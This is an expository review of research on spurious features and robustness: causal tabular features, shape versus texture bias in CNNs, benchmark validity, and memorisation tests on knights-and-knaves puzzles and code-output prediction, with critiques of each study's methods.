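If reliance on spurious features causes accuracy to fall on new data, a model limited to causal features should lose less accuracy. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks with tabular data, such as predicting a person's income, health or voting. Each column has a known meaning, so researchers can leave out a feature completely, which is much harder with the pixels of a photograph.

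The researchers used published research and expert advice to sort the features. For predicting diabetes, for example, they counted education and past smoking as causal. They counted obesity as "arguably causal", because it raises the risk of diabetes but diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain. They counted high blood pressure as anti-causal, meaning a consequence of diabetes. They then trained models on different sets of features and tested them on another group of people. For diabetes, this group was people of a different race.

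In all 16 tasks, models with access to every feature had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, on both the original and the new groups. Models restricted to causal features had a significantly larger drop in accuracy in 7 tasks. They had a smaller drop in only one, predicting deaths in hospital, where they gave the most common answer every time, so their small drop is a sign of underfitting.

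In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy on the new groups. A consequence of a disease can be a good sign of it in many populations, even though the consequence does not cause the disease.

Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that they probably misclassified some features, so they tried removing or adding features one at a time and tested 500 random subsets per task. Almost none of these feature sets did better on the new groups than the full set. The exceptions came from a task that involved predicting whether students would answer a question correctly, where models improved without the feature that identified the skill being tested. This is odd, because that skill is clearly a cause of whether students answer correctly.

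Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, dispute what the experiment shows about causal features. They examined three of the tasks in which the restricted models had done especially badly. Many of the supposedly causal features' relationships to the outcome changed greatly in the new group, while those of many non-causal features barely changed. They argue that a true causal mechanism should stay the same, so either the classification of features was wrong or unmeasured factors were affecting the outcome.

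This is a reasonable explanation of the results, but it makes the theory hard to use. If a changed relationship proves that a feature was not properly causal, no experiment can count against the claim that causal features transfer. Nastl and Hardt also doubt that causal relationships are always stable. They cite research in which smaller classes improved learning in Tennessee but did much less in California.

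The two sides agree that causal features should have an advantage when the change between groups is large enough. Machlanski and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data, in which the outcome *y* depends on a causal feature *x* and a set of non-causal features **r**:

*y* = *ax* + *s***b**·**r** + random noise with variance 1

When *s* was 1 in both the training and test data, the model with all the features predicted better than the model that used only *x*. Changing *s* to −1 in the test data reversed the non-causal relationship, and the model that used only *x* then did better.

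The formula also shows where the advantage changes sides. Suppose that *x* and the features in **r** are independent, with a mean of zero, and that each feature in **r** has a variance of 1. With enough training data, the expected squared errors are:

all features: (1 − *s*)²|**b**|² + 1

causal feature only: *s*²|**b**|² + 1

The two errors are equal at *s* = 0.5. In this example, the non-causal relationship has to lose more than half its strength before the causal model predicts better.

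## Shape and texture in image classifiers

Texture, meaning surface patterns such as fur, often predicts what an object is, but for most objects it does not determine it. A hairless cat is still a cat, so a network that recognises cats only by their fur is using a spurious feature. Shape and texture are hard to separate in a photograph because they share the same pixels, and two methods of separating them have led to opposite conclusions about whether image classifiers depend on texture.

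### Pictures with conflicting cues

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures in which shape and texture match different classes, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. This method is called cue conflict. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) scan an image with small filters.

The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They took shapes from 160 photographs of objects on a white background and textures from 48 other pictures. Both sets covered the same 16 categories, including bear, bottle and clock. All four networks in the experiment had classified every source picture correctly. Of the 1,280 resulting pictures, 1,200 combined the shape of one category with the texture of another.

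Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The researchers ignored answers that matched neither feature and calculated:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ImageNet, unlike people, tend to classify objects by texture. This became the standard view. Hermann and colleagues, for example, list texture among the well-known shortcuts.

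The same paper also compares accuracy on an original and a perturbed test set. Geirhos and colleagues repainted each ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which mostly preserves the shapes but replaces the textures. They trained some networks on the original photographs and others on the repainted ones, and counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five guesses. One of the networks, BagNet-9, can only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels.

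| Network | Training pictures | Ordinary test pictures | Repainted test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Repainted | 82.6% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-9 | Ordinary | 70.0% | 1.4% |
| BagNet-9 | Repainted | 10.9% | 10.0% |

Missing information cannot explain most of the ordinary ResNet-50's 76.5-point gap, because the same type of network scored 79.0% after training on repainted pictures. Some of the gap may still come from the unfamiliar look of the paint. BagNet-9 scored 70.0% on ImageNet photographs using only tiny patches, which suggests why a network might not learn shape. Training on repainted pictures also raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, so its preference for texture came from the training data rather than its design.

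### Three objections

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the cue-conflict experiment.

They argued that the texture in these pictures also included colour and local shape, such as contours and parts of outlines. The original definition of texture allowed this. For bottles, Geirhos and colleagues had used pictures of many bottles side by side, so a network that answered "bottle" may have recognised the shape of one of the small bottles.

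Another objection was that the texture filled the background as well as the object. A convolutional network uses evidence from the whole image, so this larger area gave texture an advantage. A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues supports this objection. The networks' texture bias was weaker when the texture appeared only inside an object's outline, on a white background. Hermann and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues in which networks classified images by shape more often as the background texture faded.

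The last objection was that the human participants answered by clicking on icons of each object's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape. In another control, Geirhos and colleagues told ten people to ignore shape and answer by texture, and these people still had a substantial shape bias. This suggests that people find shape hard to ignore, but it does not rule out an effect of the icons. Burgert and colleagues used written labels in their experiment, but they did not show people pictures with conflicting shape and texture, so the size of any effect from the icons is unknown.

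### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues proposed suppressing one feature at a time and measuring how much accuracy survives. They chose 50 photographs for each of 16 categories, mostly the ones that a ResNet50 had classified most confidently, and altered them in four ways:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
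- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. They could also answer "not clear". A network's answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 50%. The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

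| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

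Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The basic ResNet50 lost about 70 points of accuracy when they disrupted local shape and less than 20 when they reduced texture. Counting an answer only if its probability was above 50% made the networks look somewhat weaker, but not enough to change the conclusion. When the most probable category counted as the answer, accuracy rose from 28% to 36% with local shape disrupted and from 80% to 84% with texture reduced.

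The pattern also held for 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which depended more on local shape than on texture. On average, accuracy fell to 24% of its original level without local shape and to 62% without texture. Corn, guacamole and stone walls were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images were more sensitive to the loss of texture, and most of those trained on medical images were sensitive to the loss of colour. Reliance on a feature therefore depends on the task as well as the type of network.

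The modern networks' better results are harder to interpret. Modern training often includes deliberately damaged images, such as ones with patches blanked out, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this damage may resemble their shuffling. A network could then tolerate shuffled images because it was trained on similar ones, rather than because it relies less on local shape.

### How well the filters hit their targets

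The comparison is informative only if each filter removes mainly the feature it targets. Burgert and colleagues checked this on 800 photographs. Their texture score combines the variation in brightness within small windows with the share of the image's energy in fine detail. Their shape score combines two measures of how closely the edges match those in the original. An unaltered photograph scores 100% on both.

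| Alteration | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 52% | 80% |
| Gaussian blur | 35% | 66% |
| Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid | 100% | 18% |
| Rotating the pieces of a 6 × 6 grid | 100% | 29% |

Each alteration affected its target most, but the bilateral filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Accuracy may therefore have fallen more after shuffling partly because shuffling was the stronger alteration. The texture score also cannot exceed 100%, so it would not show any false detail that the seams between the shuffled pieces add.

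The human results point to the same imbalance. People kept 98% of their accuracy after the bilateral filter, so the filter was almost purely label-preserving. They kept only 76% after the 6 × 6 shuffle, which evidently removed some of the information they needed.

### Preference and reliance

A cue-conflict test measures preference, which is the feature that decides the answer when two features disagree, while a suppression test measures reliance, which is how much accuracy depends on a feature being present. The two can differ. For example, a hypothetical network that picks the category with the most evidence could favor texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still classify images correctly without texture if shape alone provides enough evidence.

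| Network | Evidence from texture | Evidence from shape | Choice in a conflict | Without texture | Without shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | Texture | Right | Right |
| B | 3 | 0 | Texture | Wrong | Right |

Both networks have a shape bias of 0%, but only B needs texture to classify images correctly. ResNet-50's results could fit a pattern like A's, in which the network usually classifies by texture when shape and texture conflict, but can usually rely on shape when the texture is weak.

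Network A uses both features, but removing either one alone does not lower its accuracy, so a researcher who suppressed one feature at a time might conclude that it uses neither. To guard against this, Burgert and colleagues also suppressed two features at once. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained and very low when only colour remained.

### Comparing filters of equal strength

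Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, defend the view that convolutional networks rely more on texture than on shape. They agree that the cue-conflict and suppression results need not contradict each other, but object that the earlier suppression study compared alterations of unequal strength. A large drop in accuracy can mean that a network relies heavily on the altered feature, or that the alteration destroyed more of the information that distinguishes the categories.

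To estimate this damage, they described each picture by a fixed set of measurements of its patterns at various scales and positions, without using any of the networks under test. They then calculated how well the 16 categories separate:

*J* = scatter between categories / scatter within categories

damage = 1 − *J*(altered pictures) / *J*(original pictures)

A Gaussian blur reduced texture, and bending the images along a grid disrupted shape, each at many strengths. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

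But Jiang and colleagues changed the filters as well as matching their strength. At one pair of settings not matched for damage, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending, including ResNet50, which kept 64% of its accuracy after blurring and 72% after bending. The new filters may therefore explain the reversal as much as the matching does. Bending avoids the seams that shuffling creates, and a Gaussian blur damages edges more than a bilateral filter does.

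Jiang and colleagues fitted the damage measure to the same 800 original pictures that served as the reference, which probably makes the originals look unusually well separated. The measure may therefore overstate the damage from any alteration, and the size of the overstatement may differ between blurring and bending. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the chosen filters, networks, pictures and measurements.

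### A new test of preference

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, think a network's preference for shape or texture is worth measuring, but the original cue-conflict pictures are unsuitable for it. They asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures and calculated how far the answers agreed beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on the original pictures was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. If people cannot agree on what a texture shows, a network's failure to choose it is weak evidence of what the network prefers.

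They also criticise the shape-bias formula for not measuring how often a network recognises either feature. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that identifies 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. The score can also rise when a network gets worse. When Kim and colleagues progressively reduced the numerical precision of ResNet networks, accuracy on ImageNet fell but shape bias on the original pictures rose.

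Their replacement has 6,000 pictures that show shape or texture in a purer form, from 10 classes that people recognise mainly by shape and 10 that they recognise mainly by texture. They rank all of a network's possible answers and calculate:

sensitivity = average of 1 / (rank of the correct answer)

A correct answer scores 1 if it is ranked first and 0.25 if it is ranked fourth. Texture preference is sensitivity to texture divided by the sum of the sensitivities to shape and texture. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on the new pictures and 0.77 on the old ones.

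This result weakens the claim that ResNet-50 has a strong bias towards texture but doesn't refute the original observation. The new score compares how well a network recognises each feature when it appears alone, not which feature determines the prediction when both are present. The shapes and textures also come from different classes, so the balance between them depends partly on which classes the researchers chose. Researchers still use both older kinds of test. *The Shape of Events* (2026), for example, applies cue conflict and patch shuffling to the same networks.

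### Availability

Hermann and colleagues showed in experiments with artificial data that a network may rely on a feature that is more available, meaning easier to extract, over one that is more predictive. A feature can be more available because it covers more of the image, which could explain why background texture has such an advantage in cue-conflict pictures.

Researchers tested how a feature's area affects a classifier's reliance on it, using pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the class. When the two colours were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 relied more on the colour of the larger shape. It could do so even when that colour was less predictive. On bird photographs whose backgrounds suggested the wrong class, accuracy improved when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour.

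For a simplified network with one hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues derive how availability and predictivity trade off. Let *a* be the strength of a feature's signal and let *μ* measure its predictivity, so that the feature alone indicates the correct class with probability Φ(*μ*), with Φ defined as in the probit transform. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when:

*a*₁*μ*₁ > *a*₂*μ*₂

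A feature that is right 90% of the time has a *μ* of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a *μ* of about 1.04. The less predictive feature therefore has more influence once its signal is about 1.24 times as strong as the other's. The derivation relies on several approximations, so real networks may switch at a different point. Availability creates no such bias in a purely linear network.

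If a test makes a cue larger or more vivid than it is in ordinary photographs, a network can detect the cue more easily. The test may then exaggerate how much the cue influences the network's answers on ordinary photographs.

### When benchmarks disagree

Researchers have developed many training methods to reduce reliance on spurious features, and purpose-built benchmarks to compare these methods. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that these benchmarks often rank the methods differently. The best method on Waterbirds, which pairs birds with misleading backgrounds, was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

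These benchmarks score a method by its accuracy on its worst group of test items, such as water birds on land. Bell and colleagues proposed three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- **Failure of ordinary training:** a network trained in the usual way should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- **Discriminative power:** different methods should get different scores.
- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones.

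Convergent validity requires a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues compare an ordinary network with one whose training gives extra weight to small groups, which discourages it from using the spurious feature:

*K* = log [ P(worst group's labels | reweighted network) / P(worst group's labels | ordinary network) ]

A high *K* means that the spurious correlation is a major source of difficulty. A benchmark has higher convergent validity if its agreement with other benchmarks declines more steeply as the difference in *K* grows. The table shows six of the eleven benchmarks assessed, with the standard deviation of their scores in percentage points.

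| Benchmark | *K* | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 | All three |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 | All three |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 | All three |
| MNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 | All but convergent validity |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 | All but convergent validity |
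| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 | None |

NICO++, CheXpert, CivilComments, Citybirds and a benchmark of coloured digits also pass. Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants as a check, with a spurious feature that networks could hardly detect, and it failed as expected. They do not count MNLI's result against it, because its creators never intended it as a test of spurious correlations.

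The criteria have no fixed pass marks, and some verdicts are close. For example, MetaShift's spread across methods is only slightly larger than ImageNetBG's. Waterbirds and Citybirds share the highest convergent validity, but Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, so some of their agreement comes from their shared design. CelebA passes, but Bell and colleagues still say that nobody should use it as a benchmark, because it links hair colour to annotators' judgements of whether a person is male or female.

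Two valid benchmarks can disagree because they measure different things. NICO++ has a *K* of −0.47, so spurious correlation is not its main difficulty, but it is a major one in Waterbirds. Bell and colleagues therefore recommend calculating *K* for a new dataset and choosing the method that does best on the valid benchmark with the closest value. They compared this approach with choosing the method with the highest average over all benchmarks or over the valid ones, and it was best or tied for best on five of eight datasets. Some gains were very small. On Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, worst-group accuracy was 59.25% with this approach and 58.65% with the method that had the best average over all benchmarks.

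## Logic puzzles and programs with recomputed answers

When researchers alter a logic puzzle or a computer program, a computer can work out the new answer exactly, whereas people have to judge whether an altered review or photograph still has a clear correct answer. Researchers can also generate the puzzles themselves and train a model on some of them. They then know which puzzles the model has seen, so they can test for memorisation directly.

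### Knights and knaves

On an imaginary island, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The task is to work out who is which from what the islanders say. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, give an example with two islanders. Oliver claims that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Jacob claims that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight, which means that they are both of the same kind. There are four possibilities:

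| Oliver | Jacob | Oliver's claim | Jacob's claim | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | False | True | No, a knight would be lying |
| Knight | Knave | True | False | Yes |
| Knave | Knight | False | False | No, a knight would be lying |
| Knave | Knave | False | True | No, a knave would be telling the truth |

Oliver is therefore a knight and Jacob a knave. In general, let *B* be true if an islander is a knight and let *S* be that islander's statement. A solution for *N* islanders has to make this formula true:

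(*B*₁ ⇔ *S*₁) ∧ (*B*₂ ⇔ *S*₂) ∧ … ∧ (*B*ₙ ⇔ *S*ₙ)

A program can find every solution for *N* islanders by trying all 2^*N* combinations, which is only 256 for eight islanders. Xie and colleagues kept only puzzles with exactly one solution. For each size from three to eight islanders, they made 1,000 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. There are about 10²⁴ eight-person puzzles of the kind they generated, so a model is very unlikely to have seen a newly generated one before. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) still uses the puzzles, partly because they are unlikely to be in a model's earlier training data.

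### Changing the logic or the wording

Xie and colleagues changed the logic of a puzzle by replacing either one islander's whole statement or one small part of it. For example, if Oliver's claim changes from "Jacob is a knave" to "Jacob is a knight", the solution becomes that both are knights. The program kept a changed puzzle only if it had exactly one solution and that solution differed from the original one. These are label-changing perturbations, so a model that repeats the answer it learned in training will always be wrong.

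They also made four changes to the wording that left the logic alone:

- They gave the islanders unusual names, such as Zephyr and Elowen.
- They replaced knights and knaves with another pair, such as saints and sinners.
- They put the statements in a different order.
- They swapped the two roles, so that knaves told the truth and knights lied.

The changed puzzles have the same number of islanders and need the same kind of reasoning, so they should be about as hard as the originals. This is less certain for any single puzzle, because a new statement can make it easier or harder to solve.

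### The memorisation score

Xie and colleagues measure memorisation with a score that combines success on a puzzle with failure on its changed version:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

Accuracy here is the share of original puzzles that the model solves. The consistency ratio is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after the change. The score is therefore the share of all puzzles that the model solves only in their original form. The table shows three hypothetical models, each tested on 100 puzzles.

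| Model | Originals solved | Also solved after the change | Consistency ratio | Score | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 45 | 0.47 | 0.50 | Memorising |
| B | 95 | 90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Reasoning |
| C | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | Not solving |

Models B and C have the same low score for different reasons. Model B solves almost every puzzle and rarely fails after a change. Model C solves so few that its score could not exceed 0.10 even if it failed every changed puzzle. Xie and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a sign of reasoning only if accuracy is high.

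A high score also needs checking, because a model can fail on a changed puzzle by chance. Suppose a model has no memory of the training puzzles and solves each puzzle, original or changed, with probability *p*. Its expected score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. A score well above 0.25 means the model does better on the originals, which could be because it memorized them or because the changed puzzles are harder.

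The score also equals the model's accuracy minus its consistency as defined for contrast sets. BERT's results on the experts' film reviews would give a "memorisation score" of 0.16, although BERT had not trained on those test reviews. Comparing scores on training puzzles with scores on unseen puzzles is therefore important.

### Results after fine-tuning

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on the puzzles, Llama3-8B for up to 50 passes through the training set and GPT-4o-mini for five. They trained some versions on questions and answers alone, and others also on worked solutions written by a program. GPT-4o-mini solved nearly all its training puzzles for the easier sizes.

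Memorisation scores on the eight-person training puzzles reached about 0.50, well above the 0.25 that chance failures could produce. Scores were higher for larger puzzles, and generally higher for Llama3-8B than for the more capable GPT-4o-mini.

The unseen test puzzles help rule out the explanation that the changed puzzles were simply harder. Both models were more consistent on the unseen five- and eight-person puzzles they solved than on the training puzzles they solved, whereas harder changes would have lowered consistency in both groups. On three-person puzzles, the two groups were about equally consistent, so there is less sign of memorisation.

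Changes to the logic produced higher scores than most changes to the wording. Xie and colleagues infer from this that the models can use their understanding of language to solve a reworded puzzle. But memorisation could also explain the result, because a stored solution remains correct when only the wording changes. A model that recognises the puzzle can repeat the solution, though it may have to substitute the new names.

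Swapping the roles was an exception. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama3-8B's memorisation score was about 0.80. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models associate knights with honesty and ignore the new definition. If so, a model could correctly work out who was lying and still call the liars "knaves", which would make every part of its answer wrong. The near-zero accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the models could not reason about the puzzle. Xie and colleagues treat this change as somewhat adversarial and base their main conclusions on the other changes.

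### Memorising and learning at the same time

During the training that led to high original scores and low perturbed scores, these models also became more accurate on unseen puzzles. Models trained on puzzles of one size generally improved on other sizes too. These gains count against the usual interpretation of such a gap, which is that the models memorised the puzzles instead of learning to solve them.

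A version of GPT-4o-mini trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, with answers but no worked solutions, solved 52% of unseen eight-person puzzles. It solved almost none before training, and guessing would solve one in 256. Memorized answers cannot explain this result, so the model must have learned something general about the task. Xie and colleagues leave open whether it learned to reason or learned shortcut rules that work for only some puzzles.

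A model can have a high memorisation score and still be able to reason. Suppose a model remembers the answer to every training puzzle and can also work out 52% of changed puzzles. It scores 100% on the originals and 52% on the changed versions, so its memorisation score is 0.48, even though it can solve about half of all new puzzles. The drop in accuracy correctly indicates that memory raised the model's score on the originals, but it doesn't show that the model relies on memory alone.

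The memorisation score can rise even as a model becomes more consistent. In an invented example, a model early in training solves 40 of 100 puzzles, 14 of them consistently. Later it solves 95, 45 of them consistently. Its score rises from 0.26 to 0.50, but the share of solved puzzles that it fails once they are changed falls from 65% to 53%. Xie and colleagues saw this pattern in both models.

They looked for further evidence of reasoning inside Llama3-8B. They gave 200 true and 200 false statements about puzzles to versions of the model trained only on answers, then fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity. In the middle layers, the classifier separated true from false statements almost perfectly. But they measured its accuracy on the same 400 statements they had fitted it to. Each layer outputs 4,096 numbers, enough for such a classifier to separate almost any 400 items,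 even randomly labelled ones. The near-perfect accuracy is therefore less informative than the comparison with the original Llama3-8B, where accuracy was usually below 90%.

In another experiment, every training answer had at least one islander's role wrong. Llama3-8B still improved on unseen puzzles, and Xie and colleagues think this may be because the answers were partly correct. Some of the improvement may also have come from learning how to present an answer, since before training the model solved almost no three-person puzzles when prompted without an example, although guessing would solve one in eight. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when all the answers were wrong, but it did improve when at most half were wrong.

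Other research has found memorisation and general learning in the same network. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models learned tasks in which a small share of the training answers were wrong. Even after memorising the wrong answers, the models still computed the correct ones internally. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Even when 80% of the labels were wrong, they could extract a component that was almost perfect on new problems. Fitting the wrong labels had suppressed this component's effect on the network's output.

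Xie and colleagues tried to predict which puzzles a model had memorised. They compared training puzzles that the model solved consistently with those it solved only in their original form. A classifier given the text and length of three-person puzzles, their worked solutions and the model's responses could tell the two groups apart only moderately well. Its AUC was 0.63 for both models when they had trained on answers alone, and 0.79 for GPT-4o-mini trained on worked solutions, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

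### Memorisation scores for different training methods

*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used the memorisation score to compare two ways of training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the puzzles. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote out its reasoning and received a reward for a correct answer in the right format. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model generated several solutions and the researchers trained it on a correct one.

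Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on unseen puzzles with little or no increase in the memorisation score. Fine-tuning raised that score quickly but improved accuracy only slightly. The researchers summarise this as fine-tuning memorising and reinforcement learning generalising. However, they fine-tuned the model on its shortest correct solutions, while reinforcement learning let it write more, and its responses became four times as long. Longer reasoning may account for part of the difference.

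The reinforcement-learning version trained on puzzles with three to seven islanders but solved 67% of those with eight, up from 1%. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which had no special training on the puzzles, solved 83%.

Scores on the same kind of puzzle also depend on how researchers run the test. *Logic-RL* reports that OpenAI's o1 solved 20% of eight-person puzzles, while Xie, Huang and colleagues report 86%. The cause is unclear, but the 66-point difference between these two unaltered tests is larger than most gaps that researchers attribute to memorisation.

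### Predicting what a program returns

Programs offer the same advantage as the puzzles, since running a program on a changed input gives the new correct answer. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) uses CRUXEval, a benchmark in which a model must predict the output of a short Python function for a given input without running the code. Spiess et al. generated ten new inputs for each of 684 functions. In the table, the figures for original inputs use one input per function, and those for changed inputs are averages over the ten new ones.

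| Model | Original inputs | Changed inputs | Gap | All ten changed inputs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 19.5 points | 56.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | −0.3 points | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 0.2 points | 82.8% |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.3% | 65.1% | 2.2 points | 33.5% |

Spiess and colleagues compare GPT-5.2's 99% in the first column with its 56% in the last and conclude that its predictions are much less reliable than the benchmark suggests. But as with contrast sets, a model has more chances to fail when it has to get every variant right. If GPT-5.2's errors on changed inputs were independent, it would get all ten right for only about 10% of functions. It did so for 56%, so its errors were concentrated in certain functions. The gap of 19.5 points is the better measure of how much changing the inputs lowered its accuracy.

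GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell when the researchers changed other parts of the test:

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 99% |
| Inputs | 79.6% | 99.4% |
| Structure of the code, but not what it does | 76.4% | 95.8% |
| Variable names | 75.8% | 98.4% |
| Instructions to the model | 76.2% | 99.4% |

The last row is the most revealing because the functions and inputs were the original ones and only the instructions changed. The new instructions told the model to pay attention to data types and to report an error if the code would cause one. With these instructions, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell 23 points on the original inputs and was 76.0% on the changed inputs, so the gap between the two sets almost disappeared. Someone who used only these instructions would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was moderately accurate and robust to changed inputs.

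Memorisation could explain this pattern. CRUXEval has been public since 2024, so GPT-5.2 may have learned the answers together with the standard instructions. Changing any part of the familiar item would then lower its accuracy to what it can achieve without those stored answers, roughly 76% to 80%. The experiment did not test for memorisation directly. The new instructions also caused GPT-5.2 to wrongly predict that the code would fail in about 4% of the cases it had previously answered correctly.

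The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro is less clear because Spiess and colleagues used each model's default settings. The default reasoning effort is "none" for GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, and "high" for Gemini 3, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*. The standard instructions also told the models to output only the answer. GPT-5.2 therefore probably had to predict the output immediately, while Gemini could first trace the code step by step.

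This difference could explain why Gemini did better on changed inputs, but not why GPT-5.2 did so much better on the original ones. It suggests that the 19.5-point gap should not be taken as evidence of a general limit on GPT-5.2. Gemini may also have memorised the benchmark, since a model that can work out the answers will show no gap whether or not it has memorised them. Running GPT-5.2 with more reasoning would show how much of its gap remains.

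Spiess and colleagues also tested inputs that make a program fail. With the standard instructions, which do not mention errors, GPT-5.2 identified the right error only 15% of the time. When they told it to report errors and gave an example, it reached 81%. Most of the initial failure therefore came from the instructions rather than an inability to follow the code.

### Whether more accurate models are more fragile

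The results for GPT-5.2 might suggest that the highest scores are the least trustworthy. *Perception Without Engagement* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim about 17 models that process both text and video. The models watched a video, read a list of events in it and selected those that caused the final event. In one perturbed version, the researchers added invented causes to the list, keeping only those that a language model rated as more probable than the true causes. A model relying on plausibility would therefore tend to choose the invented ones.

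The baseline score is the average share of true causes that a model selects, which ranged from 20% to 48%. Liang and colleagues measured fragility by a flip rate:

flip rate = items that switch from all true causes to the invented ones / items with all true causes selected at first

Across the models, baseline score and flip rate had a correlation of 0.83. Liang and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy comes with greater fragility.

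The raw drop in score would have produced such a correlation almost automatically, because a model with a low original score can't drop far. Every model scored between 0.4% and 11.9% with the invented causes present, so the raw drop is nearly the same as the original score. The flip rate partly avoids this problem because it counts only items that a model first got fully right. But the share of its original score that each model lost, which also allows for the starting level, gives a very different result. The first and last correlations below can be calculated from the published scores.

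| Measure of fragility | Correlation with baseline score |
|---|---|
| Points lost | 0.95 |
| Flip rate | 0.83 |
| Share of the baseline score lost | 0.26 |

With only 17 models, a correlation of 0.26 could easily arise by chance. Keye-1.5 and GPT-5.1 show why the measures disagree. Keye-1.5 fell from 47.8% to 3.6%, and GPT-5.1 from 25.8% to 1.0%. Both lost more than 90% of their original score, with GPT-5.1 losing a slightly larger share. Yet the flip rate was 70.0% for Keye-1.5 and only 20.8% for GPT-5.1.

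The flip rate is lower for GPT-5.1 because a model counts as flipped only if it abandons the true causes and selects as many invented causes as there were true ones. A model that selects fewer, or picks other events, fails without counting as flipped. Weaker models may also get more of their initial answers right by luck, and would then give more scattered answers to the changed version. The correlation of 0.83 may therefore partly reflect how systematically a model selects events, so it is weak evidence that better models depend more on plausible text.

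On ImageNet, by contrast, more accurate networks lost fewer points on the new photographs. Their scores stayed well above zero, so a high baseline did not force a large drop. Baseline accuracy limits how many points a model can lose, but models with the same baseline can have very different gaps, as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did in the program test.

There is stronger evidence that the video models rely on text in general. When Liang and colleagues replaced the videos with blank frames, 15 of the 17 models selected more of the original causes than with the real videos. The correct answer was now that none of the events caused the outcome "based on this video", but the models chose it only 9% to 34% of the time.

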